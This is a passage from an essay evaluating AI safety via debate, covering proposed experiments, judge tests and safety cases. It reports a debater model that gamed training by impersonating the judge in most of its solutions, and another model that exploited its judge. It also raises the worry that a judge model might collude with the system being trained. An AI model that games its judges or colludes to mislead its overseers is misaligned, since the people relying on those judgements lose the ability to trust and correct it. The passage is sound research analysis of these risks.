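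The same experiment could test the judges if the model also built arguments for false answers, with the same limit on ρ. If the rule for combining subclaims is sound, at least a quarter of the subclaims that Bob would pick in the first round must be false. If experts reject only a tenth of them, either the experts are missing errors or the rule is wrong, and researchers would know to check both possibilities before blaming the protocol.

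In Carro and colleagues' study of debates between people, judges were right 57.6% of the time, which leaves much room for improvement. The questions were hard because the subject was unfamiliar, not because they required long reasoning. A proper test would use questions that take many steps to settle, trained judges, and dishonest debaters who earn money for winning and can study the judges' past mistakes.

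Such a test can be small. If the honest side won only 90% of debates, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning 29 in a row. Ruling out a 99% win rate in the same way takes 299 straight wins. The smaller test would be practical even if each debate took a day. A loss would not by itself show that the bet had failed, because researchers could change the rules and try again, as the OpenAI team did in 2019. I would call the bet a failure if dishonest debaters again found something like the obfuscated argument and no change of rules stopped it.

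### What needs a company's models

Google DeepMind's experiment with mathematics problems shows how training can fail. Without a critic, Alice, the model writing the solutions, learned to include passages impersonating the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. This did not happen when there was a critic. The team thinks the most critical open question is whether debate also helps where nobody has the true answers.

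Experimenters cannot tell whether a model is honest on a task if they cannot check its answers. They therefore need tasks whose answers they know but can hide from the judges and the training process, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments. The tasks must also be too hard for the judges to solve even with plenty of time. If the model's accuracy on these tasks held steady while its reward rose, that would be good evidence that debate works beyond what its judges can check.

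The blind test with planted goals is harder to pass. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a mild version, in which the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Early on, Alice sometimes mentioned the instruction, but training soon taught Alice to ignore it and solve the problems. This also happened without a critic, so it is little evidence for debate in particular. A goal learned in earlier training is probably harder to remove than an instruction.

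To check whether its debaters had stopped improving, the same team matched each version of Alice against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Neither debater improved consistently after about 40% of training, and they did not seem to be cycling through the same strategies. This is a useful check on whether training has settled, but it can't detect strategies that both debaters avoided throughout.

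Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training at all. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, a team at Arcadia Alignment picked the best of many sampled answers and criticisms on 28 questions about code, puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing its best criticisms made no clear difference. Google DeepMind found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and concluded that Alice and Bob must train together. The Arcadia team suspects that its questions were too easy, or that it hadn't pushed Alice hard enough for a better critic to matter. If an untrained critic turns out to be enough, the equilibrium theorems will matter less, because developers will get the benefit of criticism without the game the theorems describe.

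I am more worried by another Google DeepMind result, in which Bob improved only slowly when the team used the true answers to reward it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. Bob could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained only to do that. The team suspects that the judge was too hard to sway or too noisy. If the problem persists with better judges, rewarding a model for arguing for the truth could fail to teach it to convince the judge, even when the model can recognise the right answer.

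Outsiders can run small versions of these experiments, but the results may be hard to interpret. Wells and colleagues trained a smaller open model to debate and found that it increasingly exploited the judge. According to the Google DeepMind team, that model had nearly mastered its mathematics problems before training began, which is probably why the researchers restricted its private reasoning to leave room for improvement. When such a model fails, nobody can tell whether a stronger model would have succeeded on harder problems.

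The safety case needs a company's cooperation most of all. Buhl and colleagues note that several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. I know of no such document that relies on debate. To pass, a company would have to defend all four claims in the 2025 sketch to reviewers who could examine the system and had the authority to reject the case.

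Those reviewers would have to examine the judges as well as the debaters. In the sketch, a model stands in for the human judges, and Buhl and colleagues worry that it might deliberately misrepresent them, perhaps while colluding with the system in training. They suggest arguing that the judge model is too weak to scheme, but are unsure this would work for a judge capable enough to be useful. Reviewers should also ask whether they would reach the same decision if the company removed every mention of debate. If so, their decision rests on monitoring or the sealed datacentre, and the theory has not yet made a practical difference.

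### What a failure would be worth

Resolution also aims to find obstacles such as a proof that debate cannot work, and such a proof would justify part of the investment in at least two ways. It might rule out some of the other methods companies plan to use to have models supervise models. Because it would depend on stated assumptions, researchers could also see which assumption to give up, as they could with the black-box assumption after the October lower bound.

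Much of the 2025 list would also keep its value. Six of the 14 problems have little to do with debate: the two on exploration hacking, the two on unexploitable search, the definition of honesty, and the search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The two on human judgement matter to any method that relies on people's verdicts. The remaining six would lose most of their value, though other methods that split questions into parts could still use the results on stability.

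An experimental failure is much less useful if nobody can explain it. Guan and Hou's trial of prover-estimator debate, for example, gives theorists little idea of what to change. Experimenters could avoid this by measuring stability, judge errors and training progress separately in every trial.

The bet could also fail because developers turn out not to need debate. If models trained without it did just as well on the hidden tasks and the planted goals, with judges much weaker than themselves, the companies' approach would look sufficient, and the theorems would have been a lot of work for an unneeded precaution. That would be good news, but someone would still have to run the comparison to find out.

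Timing also matters, because Irving's most likely dates for superintelligence are 2028 and 2029. Researchers could measure stability on 200 questions and hold 29 careful debates without a new theorem or an unreleased model. If nobody has done either by the end of 2027, I would say the strategy had failed in practice, even if it had produced many theorems.
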